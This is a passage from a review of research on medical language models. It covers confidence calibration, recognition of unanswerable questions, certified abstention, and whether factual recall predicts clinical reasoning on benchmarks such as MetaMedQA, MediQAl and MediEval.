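|---|---|---|
| All | 100%, 74.8% | 100%, 82.7% |
| Confidence of at least 0.5 | 88.1%, 81.3% | 99.9%, 82.9% |
| Confidence of at least 0.8 | 63.1%, 91.3% | 97.3%, 84.1% |
| Confidence of at least 0.9 | 52.9%, 93.4% | 93.2%, 85.9% |

At a confidence threshold of 0.9, Jev looks more reliable than GPT-6 Sol, but only because GPT-6 Sol gives high confidence to nearly all its answers. When a stricter threshold reduced GPT-6 Sol's coverage to about half, similar to Jev's, its accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 93.9% for Jev. A fair comparison therefore requires the models to have equal coverage, even if that means using different thresholds.

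No confidence threshold helps much if a model is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On 915 difficult published cases, Jev gave only 17% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, and about a quarter of those were wrong.

### An exam with unanswerable questions

Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, built MetaMedQA to test whether models notice that they can't answer. Metacognition is awareness of one's own knowledge and thinking. MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions, 1,273 from MedQA and 100 about the Glianorex, the invented organ. Each question has its four original options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer".

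For 1,096 questions, one of the four original options is still correct. For another 115, none of the four is correct, so the right answer is "None of the above". The remaining 162 are the 100 Glianorex questions and 62 malformed ones, some of which refer to a missing image. The right answer to all 162 is "I don't know or cannot answer".

Missing-answer recall, a form of answer substitution, is the share of the 115 questions for which a model chooses "None of the above". Unknown recall is the share of the 162 unanswerable questions for which it chooses "I don't know". Models also rate their confidence in each answer.

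Griot and colleagues tested twelve models, all now old, and found that they gave confident answers even when the correct option was absent. GPT-4o answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, but its missing-answer recall, the share of questions with no correct option that it recognised as such, was 46.1%. Its unknown recall was 3.7%, or six questions out of 162, which *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports was the best of the twelve.

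Guessing at random among six options would have given an unknown recall of about 17%, so GPT-4o was avoiding "I don't know". When the prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable, its unknown recall rose to between 44.4% and 51.8%. Because a warning can't add medical knowledge, much of the original failure came from how the model approached the task, which resembled an ordinary exam where "I don't know" is never the correct answer.

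Unknown recall also has to be read together with accuracy on the answerable questions, because a program that always chose "I don't know" would have an unknown recall of 100% but get 88% of the exam wrong.

*Could you be wrong* argues that the option a model picks is not enough to show that it lacks metacognition. It describes a model that, in its explanation, recognised a question as hypothetical and identified the real medicine behind its reasoning. This is a fair objection to the word "metacognition", but a patient who saw only the chosen option would still be misled.

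### What a current model does with the same exam

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave GPT-6 Sol the exam without warning. It answered 94.6% of the answerable questions correctly. Its missing-answer recall was 73.9%, far above GPT-4o's, but its unknown recall was only 8.6%.

GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" 16 times, 14 of them correctly. In signal detection terms, this gives a sensitivity of about 1.6 and a criterion of about 2.1, far stricter than GPT-4o's criterion of 0.51 on MKJ. These estimates are rough because they depend on only two wrong uses of the option. They suggest that GPT-6 Sol could partly tell the unanswerable questions from the rest but chose "I don't know" only when the evidence for it was very strong. On PubMedQA, where no option mentions ignorance, it similarly underused "maybe", choosing it for only 14 of the 55 questions with inconclusive evidence.

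Some answers that count as failures are defensible. On the Glianorex questions, which are about an organ that doesn't exist, GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" 28 times, which is reasonable, and one of the four invented medical answers 63 times. With reasoning switched off, it chose "None of the above" 56 times and an invented answer 40 times. Reasoning may have helped it construct a case for an invented answer, though each version ran only once.

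GPT-6 Sol also chose an ordinary option for 55 of the 62 malformed questions. When a question's image is missing, a model can sometimes answer from the remaining text, and GPT-6 Sol may have seen the complete version in training. Unknown recall counts all 55 answers as failures to recognise ignorance.

Reporting only the overall score hides whether a model recognises what it does not know. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes MetaMedQA and scores it by plain accuracy, so a model that never chose either of the added options could still score 80%.

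### Offering a way out

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models react to missing information and to an option to abstain. The study used MedQA and a private set of clinical questions. Each question had four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed key details, and one with both changes.

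One study measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, treating a model as less certain when its prediction sets contained more answer options. Adding an option to abstain affected this measure much more than removing key details did. Abstention improved little with larger models, solved examples or step-by-step reasoning.

The models were nearly as certain without the removed details, which is worrying if those details were necessary. But another language model chose which details to remove, and some questions may have remained answerable. Adding an option to abstain also increases measured uncertainty partly because a set can include that option too. The results are therefore better evidence that models seldom react to missing details than that an option to abstain helps them recognise what they do not know. The models abstained most often when a question had both changes, as they should.

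### Whether metacognition is one ability

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalysed MetaMedQA with two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1-nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5. Each model gave an answer, a confidence score and a judgment of whether it needed more information.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
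| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing-answer recall | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unknown recall | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The study argues that metacognition is a set of separate abilities, so saying that models either have it or lack it is misleading. GPT-5.5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the model failed to recognise about a third of the absent answers and nearly half of the unanswerable questions. Its average confidence in wrong answers was also high.

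The results from these two models can't show that the measures capture separate abilities, because GPT-5.5 did better on every measure, as we would expect if they all depended on a single ability. A third model that was strong on one measure and weak on another would be more informative.

A good confidence score doesn't guarantee that a model will notice a missing answer. When Jev and GPT-6 Sol answered MetaMedQA with the same basic instructions, Jev had better calibration (an error of 0.063, compared with 0.146) and a higher AUROC (0.845, compared with 0.801). But its missing-answer recall was 20 points lower, at 53.9%, and its unknown recall was about the same as GPT-6 Sol's, at 10.5%. Part of the difference in calibration may come from the method, since Jev computes its probabilities directly and GPT-6 Sol has to state them.

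The unknown recall scores from the two studies can't be compared directly. GPT-4.1-nano, a far weaker model, scored three times as high as GPT-6 Sol. The instructions are the most likely reason, because asking a model whether more information is needed hints that some questions can't be answered. GPT-5.5's 56.2% is also close to GPT-4o's score with a warning in the prompt.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

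Prompts can make a model more likely to say it does not know, but the model must still distinguish questions it can answer from those it cannot. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The questions came from a general science exam, a set of arithmetic problems and MedMCQA. A small component added to each model read its internal activity before it answered and gave the prediction as a number between 0 and 1.

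Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics kept out of the training data. Some of the gain may come from reading confidence from the models' internal states instead of asking the models to state it.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. They compared it with two quantities for each question. One was accuracy, defined as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on a single option, right or wrong:

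consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence score that follows consistency will therefore be high in both cases.

On MedMCQA, the models were trained on 18 subjects and tested on three others: eye diseases, skin diseases and physiology. The trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, even though it reliably chose a wrong option on many questions. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the pattern reversed, and confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy.

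Yax and colleagues conclude that the models quickly learned to judge how settled their own answers were, and later learned how well they do on particular kinds of question. The first skill carried over to new subjects, but the second helped only with questions similar to those in training. Neither reveals an error that a model holds confidently in an unfamiliar subject. The largest models in the study were still small, and they answered without reasoning, so stronger models might learn more.

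### Own knowledge or hard-looking questions

A model can predict its errors without access to its own knowledge. For example, questions about rare syndromes are hard for most models, so a model would often be justified in reporting low confidence on all of them. To separate this from self-knowledge, researchers can have a second model predict the first model's errors. If the first model has special access to what it knows, it should predict its own errors better than the second model can.

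*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on a general exam. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. A stronger model might do this by spotting wrong answers, so the researchers repeated the test with the answers hidden and again found little sign that models have special knowledge of their own correctness.

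*Masked by Consensus* (2026) made a similar comparison using models' internal activity. On factual questions, a model's own activity predicted its correctness only slightly better than a numerical summary of the question's text. For two of the three models, another model's activity worked about as well. On mathematics problems, a model's own activity had no advantage.

These results don't rule out self-knowledge, because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. When two models both fail a question, either could have predicted its own failure by judging the question hard or by recognising that it didn't know the answer. Questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong are decisive, because difficulty alone can't explain the difference.

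Evidence on the strongest models is mixed. *LLM Metacognition*, a report from the company Pareto, finds that 19 leading models largely agree on which questions are hard, but that these judgments are only weakly related to each model's own performance. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), an analysis of 20 leading models, reaches the conclusion in its title. By contrast, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* reports that recent leading models can make decisions based on confidence in their own knowledge, though this ability varies with the type of question. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes such conflicts partly to differences in how researchers measure confidence.

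The two sets of findings are compatible. A shared sense of difficulty predicts errors better than chance, so it is useful for deciding when to abstain, but much less so for identifying which facts a given model has not learned.

The study by Yax and colleagues leaves partly open whether models recognise what they do not know. Output consistency is a property of the model's own answer, so a confidence score that tracks it reflects more than how hard the question looks. But they did not check whether a confidence score trained on one model predicts another model's accuracy equally well.

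### When every answer agrees and is wrong

If a model can't detect the errors it makes consistently, one remedy is to give it outside evidence. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tried this in *Unanimously Wrong* with a system that uses the small model Qwen3-8B. The system answers each question eight times. If the answers differ, it retrieves documents about the disputed points and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

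All eight answers agreed in the first round on 59% of the MedQA questions, and 100 of these 746 unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder exam, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. Counting votes can't identify these errors, because all eight votes agree. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, found the same weakness in seven open-weight models and recommend using disagreement as "a triage filter, never as a certificate of correctness."

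Wang and colleagues' method, ProbeGuard, adds two checks for unanimous answers. One tests whether the eight written explanations support each other. Wang and colleagues expect explanations of a wrong answer to diverge because no real mechanism supports it. However, a model that has firmly learned a false mechanism could cite it all eight times. The check is weak, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA.

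For the other check, the system searches for documents that might contradict the agreed answer, shows them to the model and has it answer eight more times. The majority answer changed for 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. The content of the documents caused these changes, since no majority answer changed when the model received the challenge without documents, and unrelated documents changed only 1% of the wrong answers.

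Right answers were far more common than wrong ones, so these percentages amount to about 27 right answers and 14 wrong ones. A changed answer is therefore a reason for doubt, but it usually does not mean the model was wrong. ProbeGuard combines the first check with the share of the eight new answers that stay the same, and reaches an AUROC of 0.685.

### What the certificate guarantees

ProbeGuard answers a question only if its combined score is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, Wang and colleagues set aside half of the questions for calibration and tried 20 levels of coverage. At each level they counted the errors among the answers that would pass. They then calculated how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the maximum allowed, α:

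p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ E)

where n is the number of answers that pass and E is the number of errors among them. A level qualifies only if p is at most 0.00125. That is the overall 5% allowance for a mistaken certificate, divided by 40 because the method tests 20 levels in each of two groups of questions.

For example, suppose 200 answers pass and the maximum error rate is 15%, which would give 30 errors on average. The level qualifies with 15 errors (p is about 0.001) but not with 16. The observed error rate therefore has to be no more than about half the maximum, so the method is conservative when there are few calibration questions.

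The method guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that the error rate among the answered questions is no higher than α. This guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to any single answer. It assumes that later questions come independently from the same distribution as the calibration questions. When Wang and colleagues pooled calibration questions from two exams with different error rates, the method could not provide any guarantee.

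With a limit of 15%, ProbeGuard answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. This certificate therefore covered answers to only about 32% of all MedQA questions.

Of the unanimous answers, 13.4% were wrong, so answering every unanimous question would have met the 15% limit. The method withheld so many answers because it had too little data to prove this. With 875 calibration questions, it answered 89% of the unanimous questions under the same limit. Under a 10% limit, which requires removing errors, it could certify no answers with the original data and only 22% of the unanimous questions with the extra data.

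Certifying answers is much easier with a more accurate model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model of similar size, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous answers, and ProbeGuard certified nearly all of them at the 15% limit without extra data. At a 10% limit, it certified 41% of them. A hospital wanting the same guarantee would have to collect several hundred of its own questions with known answers and repeat the calibration whenever its mix of cases changed.

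## What factual recall shows about clinical competence

A hospital can confirm that a model answers exam questions correctly and still not know how it will handle patients. A test of single facts helps the hospital only if its scores are related to performance on real cases. Knowing a fact could be necessary for getting the cases that depend on it right, and it could also be sufficient.

A language model can state the relevant medical fact and still choose the wrong treatment. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) includes the case of a 22-year-old man whose lips and tongue are swollen after a football hit him in the face. He has had similar episodes before, his blood pressure is normal, and he has no rash. The pattern suggests hereditary angioedema, in which the body lacks a protein that limits swelling. The best treatment on the list is fresh frozen plasma,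 which supplies the protein. Llama-3.3-70B chose epinephrine, the standard treatment for a severe allergic reaction, even though its explanation included the fact that plasma can replace the missing protein in hereditary angioedema.

### Knowing facts and looking them up

Li and colleagues call the evaluation of basic knowledge "a prerequisite for trustworthy and effective medical foundation models", because reliable reasoning needs correct facts. For example, if an answer depends on three separate facts and a model has a 90% chance of knowing each, it will know all three only 73% of the time, however well it reasons.

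The opposing view is that a model that can consult a good reference work doesn't need to memorise every dose and gene, any more than a doctor does. In the MKJ retrieval experiment, GPT-4o accepted nearly every true statement once it could read the database, but the test was drawn from the same database.

But a model needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. A search for the treatment of a suddenly swollen tongue would probably return a lot of advice about allergic reactions. To find plasma, the model first has to recognize that repeated swelling without a rash can be a sign of the hereditary disease. Looking things up is therefore a good substitute for remembering details that a model can tell it needs, such as the ingredients of a tablet, but a much poorer one for knowing which signs point to a disease. MKJ counts both kinds of fact equally, so its overall score is hard to interpret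 for a model with access to a drug database.

### Recall questions and reasoning questions

*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026) collects 32,603 questions that French medical students use to prepare for their national exams. GPT-4o sorted them into "understanding" questions, which mainly require recall, and "reasoning" questions, which require several steps. Scores averaged 5.1 points lower on the reasoning questions across all models and question formats. The table shows the four strongest models, all from 2024 or 2025. Another language model graded the open-ended answers out of 100.

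| Model | Single-answer questions: understanding, reasoning | Open-ended questions: understanding, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.8%, 70.6% | 87.4, 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1%, 63.8% | 80.3, 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2%, 58.7% | 60.4, 47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0%, 54.6% | 77.4, 63.8 |

On multiple-choice questions, the average gap was about 2 points for models trained to reason and 5.5 points for the others. This comparison makes reasoning training look more effective than it was, because several small reasoning models ran out of space before reaching an answer. One scored about 4% on both kinds of single-answer question, so it showed almost no gap. Comparing GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason, is more informative. The gap on single-answer questions was 10.4 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for o3. On open-ended questions, o3's gap was still 8.3 points.

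All of these gaps are rough estimates. A manual check found that 8.4% of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, which would tend to shrink the measured gap. Bazoge also removed every multiple-choice test question that any of three small models could answer. This probably removed many well-known facts and left unusually hard recall questions, which would shrink the gap further. The open-ended questions had no such filter and showed a larger gap. However, the model answers to open-ended reasoning questions were longer, averaging 40 words compared with 25 for recall questions, so there was more to get right.

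Even o3 missed a quarter of the single-answer understanding questions, and its error rate on the reasoning questions was four percentage points higher. If the answer key is right, missing knowledge caused far more of o3's errors than the extra difficulty of reasoning did. But a medical expert who reviewed 150 questions judged nine of the key's answers wrong and seven outdated, so some of o3's apparent errors may be faults in the key.

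Merenda and colleagues tested 77 models. Their question sets include one for expert-level knowledge and one for expert-level reasoning. o3 scored 46% on reasoning and 37% on knowledge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34% and 26%. GPT-4o did better on knowledge (13%) than on reasoning (8%). Each set has only 100 questions, so none of these differences is reliable on its own. Together with the French results, the scores suggest that missing facts still seriously limit models that reason well, at least on obscure questions, which supports the view that factual knowledge is a prerequisite.

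Merenda and colleagues also report that many open-weight models did no better than random choice and that even leading models struggled to score above 50%. But most of their questions came from MedAgentsBench, which includes only questions that fewer than half of the systems in an earlier comparison answered correctly. On its PubMedQA questions, o3 scored 23%, below the 30% for random choice, although good models score about 80% on the full PubMedQA dataset. Selecting questions this way favors those with doubtful answer keys as well as difficult ones, so the low scores don't represent medical questions in general.

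The researchers then sorted 150 questions by type of reasoning and concluded that models are worst at induction, which means inferring a general rule from particular observations. All 50 induction questions came from PubMedQA, so the result may reflect problems with that set rather than a general weakness in induction.

### When a familiar association misleads

OpenAI's o1 came first in the MedQA ranking that Vals AI published in April 2026, with 96.5%. But it scored only 48% on a test of 100 multiple-choice questions designed to mislead anyone who relies on familiar patterns. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote the questions for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a habitual method keeps people from seeing a better one.

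One question describes a patient with no brain who takes a blood thinner and has become less alert. In other patients, this combination usually suggests bleeding in the brain, and a head scan is the familiar next step. This patient can't have a brain bleed, so the right answer is to gather more information. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

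The table gives scores on these questions from three studies. Random choice would score about 20%.

| Test-taker | Score | Study |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 48% | Kim and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | Kim and colleagues |
| Five physicians (average) | 66% | Kim and colleagues |
| o3 | 68% | Merenda and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 75% | Shidara and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | Merenda and colleagues |

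Kim and colleagues suggest that models fail because their training rewards common sequences of words, such as "blood thinner" followed by "brain bleed". A model may well have learned that bleeding in the brain requires a brain, but it has to recognize that this fact matters when the question doesn't mention it and contains words usually followed by a different answer. A true-or-false statement removes this difficulty because it names both concepts and the relation between them. A high score on single statements therefore can't show that a model will use those facts when a question leaves them out.

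The study did not test the underlying facts separately, so some of the errors could be due to missing knowledge. In another question, a blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb. o1 recommended measuring again and falsely claimed that special cuffs can take blood pressure on the forehead. It may have learned this false claim, or it may have generated it to fit the usual advice to repeat the measurement. Asking o1 whether a plain statement about forehead cuffs is true would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

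*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, found no significant difference between the physicians and four newer models: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4-Fast. Since the questions need only basic medical knowledge, these models probably improved by using facts better rather than learning more of them. But newer models may instead have seen the questions in training, since they are public. Also, 53 of the 100 questions offer the option of seeking more information, and a model that has learned to be cautious would gain points whenever that option is correct.

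The comparison with physicians is also imprecise. Only five took the test, they had two hours for 100 questions, and the margin of error around their average score spans 55% to 75%. Shidara and colleagues suggest that models may be less prone to fixation than people, partly because Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 11 of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. But selecting questions that physicians missed guarantees that physicians will score badly on them, so any reasonably good model that makes different mistakes would seem to have an advantage there.

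Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built a larger test from 5,383 pairs of artificial cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is ordinary. The second keeps most of the details but replaces the decisive ones, so that a competing disease becomes the right diagnosis. They measure how often a model repeats its first diagnosis when it should have changed it:

trap rate = pairs with the first diagnosis given both times / pairs with the first case diagnosed correctly

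Chen and colleagues report high trap rates even for leading models. In over 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive evidence completely. In many others, it mentioned the evidence but analysed it too little or explained it away.

A model that solves the ordinary case can recognise the first disease, but it may not have learned the signs of the second. If it repeats the first diagnosis, the cause could be a missing fact or fixation. Testers could tell these apart by adding a true-or-false statement that links the decisive sign to the second disease. If a model judged that statement correctly in several wordings and still repeated the first diagnosis, it would have failed to use a fact it had learned.

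### Applying facts to a patient's record

*MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) tests models on UMLS facts alongside real hospital records. It pairs 2,015 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised records, with statements linking conditions, drugs and procedures. A model reads part of a record and one statement, then decides whether the statement is medically true and whether the record supports it. For example, a record might describe a patient who has reflux disease and takes omeprazole, and also mention atenolol, a blood pressure drug.

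| Statement | Medically true? | Counted as supported by the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Omeprazole treats reflux disease. | Yes | Yes |
| Aluminium hydroxide treats reflux disease. | Yes | No, the record doesn't mention this drug |
| Atenolol treats reflux disease. | No | Yes, because both terms appear |
| Insulin treats reflux disease. | No | No |

True but unsupported statements provide the most useful evidence about recall. A model that marks one as true and supported has judged the medical fact correctly but made a mistake about the patient. The 13 open-weight models that Qu and Färber trained on the task made this mistake with 20% to 41% of these statements. Llama-3.3-70B, the best model overall, answered 73.9% of all items correctly but made this mistake with 21% of the true but unsupported statements. In a real consultation, a similar mistake could lead a doctor to believe that a patient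 is already receiving a drug.

GPT-5 and GPT-4o scored 45.7% and 49.3% on the test without special training. These scores are poor evidence about either model. Neither correctly classified any false statement, although both do well on medical exams and probably know that insulin doesn't treat reflux. Qu and Färber partly blame unfamiliarity with the test's labels. The published figures also contradict each other. GPT-4o averaged 50% across the four kinds of statement and scored zero on both false kinds, so it must have classified every true statement correctly. But in the same table, it mislabelled 46.7% of the true but unsupported statements.

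The study doesn't show how often models fail to apply a known fact to a patient, because it never tested them on the statements without the records. Adding that test would be simple. If a model accepts a fact alone but misjudges it when given the record, the record must have caused the difference, provided that the model's answers are otherwise stable.

### Whether single-fact scores predict performance on cases

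None of the studies cited here tests whether a model's score on single facts predicts its performance on patient cases or in clinical use. The link is therefore still an assumption, though it sounds reasonable.

Four older models appear in both MKJ and the study by Merenda and colleagues, so their published scores can be roughly compared. The second column shows each model's accuracy on MKJ's true and false statements after the know-or-guess correction.

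| Model | MKJ, corrected for guessing | Questions with misleading associations | Hard MedQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −6% | 7% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | 30% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 34% | 45% |

The weakest model on single facts was also the weakest on both sets of exam questions, and GPT-4o was the best on all three. We would expect this if factual knowledge helped with cases. But the two middle models swap places, and four models are too few to separate the effect of medical knowledge from that of general ability.

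Results for medical models show how unstable such comparisons can be. On MKJ, the small model Meditron-7B matched the GPT models after the correction for guessing. Kim and colleagues found that Meditron3-70B, a later and much larger version, scored close to zero on the questions with misleading associations because its answers drifted off topic. On the same questions, Merenda and colleagues found that Meditron3-70B scored 44%, ten points higher than GPT-4o. Yet on the hard MedQA questions, GPT-4o scored 45% and Meditron3-70B only 22%. A researcher could therefore conclude that single-fact scores predict clinical performance well or badly, depending on the questions and the set-up.

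Researchers also have to decide what counts as good clinical performance. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had experts compare the written reasoning of twelve models with step-by-step explanations for 500 difficult questions. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, received the best score, 0.759 out of 1, ahead of o3. On the hard MedQA questions, o3 scored 78% and MedGemma-27B 33%. The two studies used different questions, and the first scored reasoning while the second scored only final answers. o3 shows users only a summary of its reasoning, so it could lose credit for steps it took but did not show. A model can also reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, so neither measure is enough alone.

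A proper validation study would use cases that each depend on an identifiable fact. Testers would check whether the model knows each fact, using several wordings and a well-chosen false version. They would then give the model each case twice, once as written and once with the fact supplied. If the model usually failed when it lacked the fact and succeeded when the testers supplied it, recall would be the limiting factor. If it knew the fact and failed both times, more factual training would probably not help.

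For example, a model might solve 90% of the cases whose key fact it knows and 40% of the others. Its single-fact score would then be a good predictor of which cases it can handle. If the figures were 70% and 65%, the score would be a poor predictor. To find out whether the scores also predict performance in clinical use, researchers would have to compare the decisions doctors make with help from many different models, and check whether single-fact scores still predict those decisions among models with similar general ability.
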